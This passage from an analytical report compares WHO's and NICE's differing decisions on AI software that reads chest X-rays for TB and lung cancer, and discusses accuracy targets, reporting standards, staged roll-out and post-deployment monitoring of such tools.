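The expert panel considered the three products that had a CE mark by January 2020: CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR. Three independent evaluations had tested them on X-rays that WHO required to be kept from developers, and the panel did not know which product was which. The evaluators set each program to detect 90% of confirmed TB cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies.

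WHO could not pool the results for methodological reasons, so it presented them as ranges. The ranges for software and human readers overlapped substantially, and the panel concluded that there was little difference between the two. The overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because two wide ranges can overlap even if the software does worse than people at most sites. However, the panel had reason to think the studies understated how well the software would compare with human readers in practice, because in many clinics general practitioners with no radiology training read the X-rays, and they may be less skilled than the readers in the studies.

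The panel based its case on accuracy and the shortage of radiologists, not on evidence that patients did better. It also noted as a drawback that the software screens only for TB. A person with a lung tumour could get a low score and go home without anyone having looked at the X-ray.

The recommendation also covered any other product that performed no worse than the three the panel had reviewed, but countries had no official list of those products. By 2024, newer versions of all three were on the market, along with many other brands. WHO then invited companies to submit their software for independent testing by FIND, a non-profit that evaluates diagnostic tests. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products met WHO's standards.

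### The revised accuracy targets

WHO (2025) announced new targets for TB screening tests in August. The 2014 target was for clinic patients, and WHO now wanted tests that could also work in communities where few people have TB. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* describes how modellers calculated the accuracy these tests would need. The whole process, including the confirmatory test, had to find at least 60% of all TB cases, and about 5% of the people sent for that test had to have TB.

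Three kinds of test came close enough, one of them with the case-finding goal relaxed to 50%. Applied to 1,000 people, of whom 10 have TB, the minimum targets work out as follows:

| Minimum target (sensitivity / specificity) | People sent for a confirmatory test | People with TB among them | Share with TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 triage test (90% / 70%) | 306 | 9 | 2.9% |
| Single screening test (90% / 80%) | 207 | 9 | 4.3% |
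| First of two screening tests (90% / 60%), then a second (85% / 70%) | 126 | about 8 | 6% |
| High-specificity test (60% / 98%) | 26 | 6 | 23% |

The last row departs most from earlier thinking because it allows a test to miss four cases in ten. WHO reasons that a cheap, simple test could reach people whom no X-ray van visits, and that finding six in ten of their cases is better than finding none. WHO wants such a test to cost no more than $2.

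The best CAD product in the seven-country comparison had a specificity of 73.5%, which exceeds the 2014 target but not the new one for a single test. Its specificity would probably be higher in community screening than among clinic patients with a cough. The new targets also allow for tools that use sound. The AI stethoscope that Cox and colleagues tested, with 77% sensitivity and 50% specificity, falls short even of the target for the first of two tests.

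WHO calls the criteria "indicative rather than absolute", and they are aimed at developers of new tests, so they don't withdraw the recommendation of CAD. They do raise a question about its use in clinics, because the 2025 document advises that people with signs or symptoms of TB go straight to a diagnostic test. Most of the multi-country accuracy studies of CAD enrolled such people. A clinic with enough molecular tests for every coughing patient should follow that advice and has little need for CAD to triage them. A clinic that runs out of tests every month still has to choose whom to test, and the software is probably a better guide than chance or order of arrival.

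### NICE's assessment for lung cancer

NICE published its guidance on these tools, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays*, on 28 September 2023. Its committee concluded that the NHS should not use the software to make clinical decisions until more evidence was available. Hospitals that already used it for patients referred by GPs could continue, provided they evaluated it properly and a clinician also reviewed each X-ray.

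The evidence review, *Artificial intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images* (Colquitt, Jordan and Court, 2024), found no eligible studies of the intended patients, people whom a GP had referred for an X-ray. When the reviewers relaxed their criteria, they found 11 studies, all retrospective. Only one involved GP patients, and it compared the software alone with a specialist alone, which is not how the NHS would use the software. Some studies excluded poor-quality X-rays or small nodules. None reported how often the software rejected an image or measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis.

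The committee worried that extra false alarms would send healthy people for CT scans and could overburden the scanners, and that missed cancers would be found later, at a more advanced stage. It thought the most promising use of AI was to pick out clearly normal X-rays, but feared automation bias among the readers.

NICE named LungIMPACT as a trial that might provide useful evidence, but the trial found that prioritisation did not measurably shorten the time to diagnosis. In June 2026, three months after those results came out, NICE's recommendations were unchanged and it still listed its last review as February 2025. LungIMPACT could not have settled the committee's main question, which was whether clinicians are more accurate with the software than without it, because the reporting staff had the software's marks in both arms.

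Meanwhile, the government has funded the use of AI on chest X-rays. In June 2023, three months before the guidance appeared, it announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics. Chest X-rays were one priority, and the hospitals that received the money were to carry out evaluations. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced further investment in June 2026. Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* (2026) reports that the government plans to spend £20 million so that every NHS trust in England uses AI on chest X-rays by 2029, as a second check for radiologists. NICE had found too little evidence for that use, and the Korean emergency department trial found no detectable gain from it.

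### Why the answers differed

Two of the three products that WHO's panel reviewed, qXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR, were also on NICE's list. WHO had three independent evaluations of qXR, but they concerned TB, so NICE's reviewers found no relevant study of it.

The biggest difference between the WHO and NICE decisions is what happens without the software. Many places where TB is common have no radiologist, so the alternative is an untrained reader or no X-ray. WHO therefore had to decide whether a program could do a reader's job, a question that stored X-rays with sputum results can largely answer. In England, a radiologist or trained radiographer reads every X-ray, usually within days, so NICE had to decide whether adding a program to that reader's work would improve the result. That depends on how people respond to the software, which cannot be measured by testing the software alone.

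If NICE had asked, as WHO did, whether a program can match a human reader, the answer might have been favourable but would not have been useful. A program that matches a radiologist adds little when the radiologist will read the X-ray anyway, unless the two make different mistakes.

False alarms also have different consequences. A false alarm for TB leads to a sputum test that costs about $30, according to Scott and colleagues, and a negative result usually ends the investigation. A false alarm for lung cancer leads to a CT scan in a system where patients already wait for scanners. The two bodies also have different roles. WHO can make a conditional recommendation on uncertain evidence and leave each country to judge whether it applies, whereas a positive recommendation from NICE would encourage a whole health service to spend money.

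The answers WHO and NICE reached both seem reasonable for the question each body faced, so neither applies automatically elsewhere. A private hospital in a country with a lot of TB and plenty of radiologists is closer to NICE's situation than to WHO's. An NHS service that planned to let software clear X-rays without a human reader would need the kind of evidence WHO examined, collected on its own patients.

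### What the reporting standards ask for

Regulators and guideline bodies depend on what published studies disclose. Researchers have agreed on reporting checklists for three stages of research on AI tools.

STARD-AI covers accuracy studies. Researchers should report where the training and test data came from, how they kept the two separate, which version of the tool they tested, how they chose the threshold, what happened to missing or unusable inputs, and how accuracy varied between groups of patients. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in live care and focuses on how the tool and its users work together. It recommends reporting how staff learned to use the tool, how often they followed its advice, what errors and malfunctions occurred, and whether the developers changed the tool during the study. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. It adds items to the usual trial checklist, including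 the version of the software, how staff obtained the input, how they handled poor-quality input, what skills users needed, and how the output fed into decisions.

None of these checklists sets a pass mark, so a study can comply fully and still have a poor design or report a useless tool. Ma and colleagues disclosed how they had chosen their cough threshold, which lets readers discount the result but doesn't make it more reliable. Full reporting is valuable mainly because it lets buyers see what went wrong.

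Reporting guidelines are voluntary unless someone requires them. In its prequalification draft, WHO asks companies to follow the older STARD checklist and similar guides, but only recommends considering the AI versions, which were still in development at the time.

### Trials first or staged release

Some people want trials before any routine use. Others would release a tool in stages, starting at a few sites, and monitor the results. The argument for staged release is strongest in TB. According to *Bridging the analog divide*, 1.23 million people died of TB in 2024, and only about 78% of those who fell ill received treatment. More than two million people therefore went untreated.

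In a district that screens 20,000 adults a year, 100 of whom have TB, asking about symptoms would find about 50 of them. CAD would find about 62 at the developer's threshold, going by Scott and colleagues' South African results, or 90 at a much lower threshold if the laboratory could cope with the extra sputum tests. Waiting three years for a trial would therefore mean 36 to 120 fewer early diagnoses. Some of the people missed would reach a clinic later, but they could infect others in the meantime. Even the lower figure favours going ahead, provided that the district can pay for it, because symptom screening misses half the cases and patients would have a confirmatory test before treatment.

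The argument for releasing a tool in stages fails if nobody has shown that the tool works on similar patients. For example, a staged release of the eleven cough programs in Lima would have sent many people with TB home falsely reassured, because the programs did little better than chance there.

In England, waiting does much less harm because radiologists keep reading the X-rays while a trial runs, but the possible harm from early release is larger. If a second check by software led to one extra CT scan for every 100 chest X-rays, England's eight million X-rays a year would produce 80,000 extra scans. Early release can also prevent a good trial, and it is the reason LungIMPACT had no group without AI.

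NICE allows use before the evidence is complete when it judges the risk acceptable, as it did with spirometry software. In October 2026 it recommended five AI tools that mark possible cancers on prostate MRI scans, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026). The guidance was a draft and came with a plan for collecting more evidence, as the title of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan* indicates. The chest X-ray committee rejected the same arrangement in 2023 because it could not tell whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

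A staged roll-out can also be a trial. A health service can't install software everywhere at once, so it can choose at random which sites wait, as in Glasgow's stepped-wedge trial. Glasgow had only three sectors to randomise, whereas England has more than 100 hospital trusts and a deadline of 2029. If the government randomised the order and recorded scans, diagnoses and cancer stage at every trust from the start, the roll-out would provide the missing comparison at little extra cost. Only trusts that don't yet use such software could take part, and their number is shrinking.

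### What monitoring must record

Device companies have to report serious incidents, but these reports include few missed diagnoses. If software clears a person who has TB, nobody at the site knows about the error. When the person becomes ill a year later, a doctor is unlikely to connect the illness with a screening X-ray. Monitoring therefore has to include deliberate checks for errors.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* recommends strict control of software versions, a new check after each substantial update, separate monitoring of patient groups, and an audit trail that links each AI result to what staff did next. In practice, a site needs roughly these records:

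| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and X-ray machine for each image | Whether a change in results follows an update or new equipment |
| Images the software rejected, and downtime | Patients who got no result, and whether they were mostly of one kind |
| The score and what the clinician decided | Whether staff follow the flags, ignore them or stop looking |
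| Date and result of the confirmatory test, and start of treatment | Whether flagged people get care |
| Test results from a random sample of people the tool cleared | Missed cases |
| Age, sex, HIV status and past TB | Whether errors fall mainly on one group |

Tracking the share of people flagged can reveal some faults quickly. At the old threshold, the Lunit update that Chen and colleagues describe would have raised that share by about 23 percentage points. At a site that takes 100 X-rays a day, chance moves the daily share by about five points, so the jump would be obvious within a day or two, before any sputum results came back. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD) Technology with Ultraportable X-ray Devices* lists "set and forget" as one way to manage a threshold. A programme that takes this approach should at least monitor the share of people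 flagged.

A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% in the district with 100 cases a year, the software misses 20 cases instead of 10. Staff who test 3,000 of the roughly 16,600 people it clears would expect to find about two missed cases before the drop and four after it. Chance could easily produce that difference, so no single district can detect the drop within a year. A national programme could if its districts used the same version and pooled their samples, so a ministry should include the sampling in its contracts and budgets before the software arrives.

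To find lung cancers the software missed, hospitals can link every X-ray to the national cancer register and count the cancers diagnosed later in people whose X-ray the software had called normal, since they can't give CT scans to thousands of people with clear X-rays. Such cancers typically took nearly six months to diagnose in LungIMPACT, so a hospital that checks after three months would miss most of them, and a year is a safer minimum.
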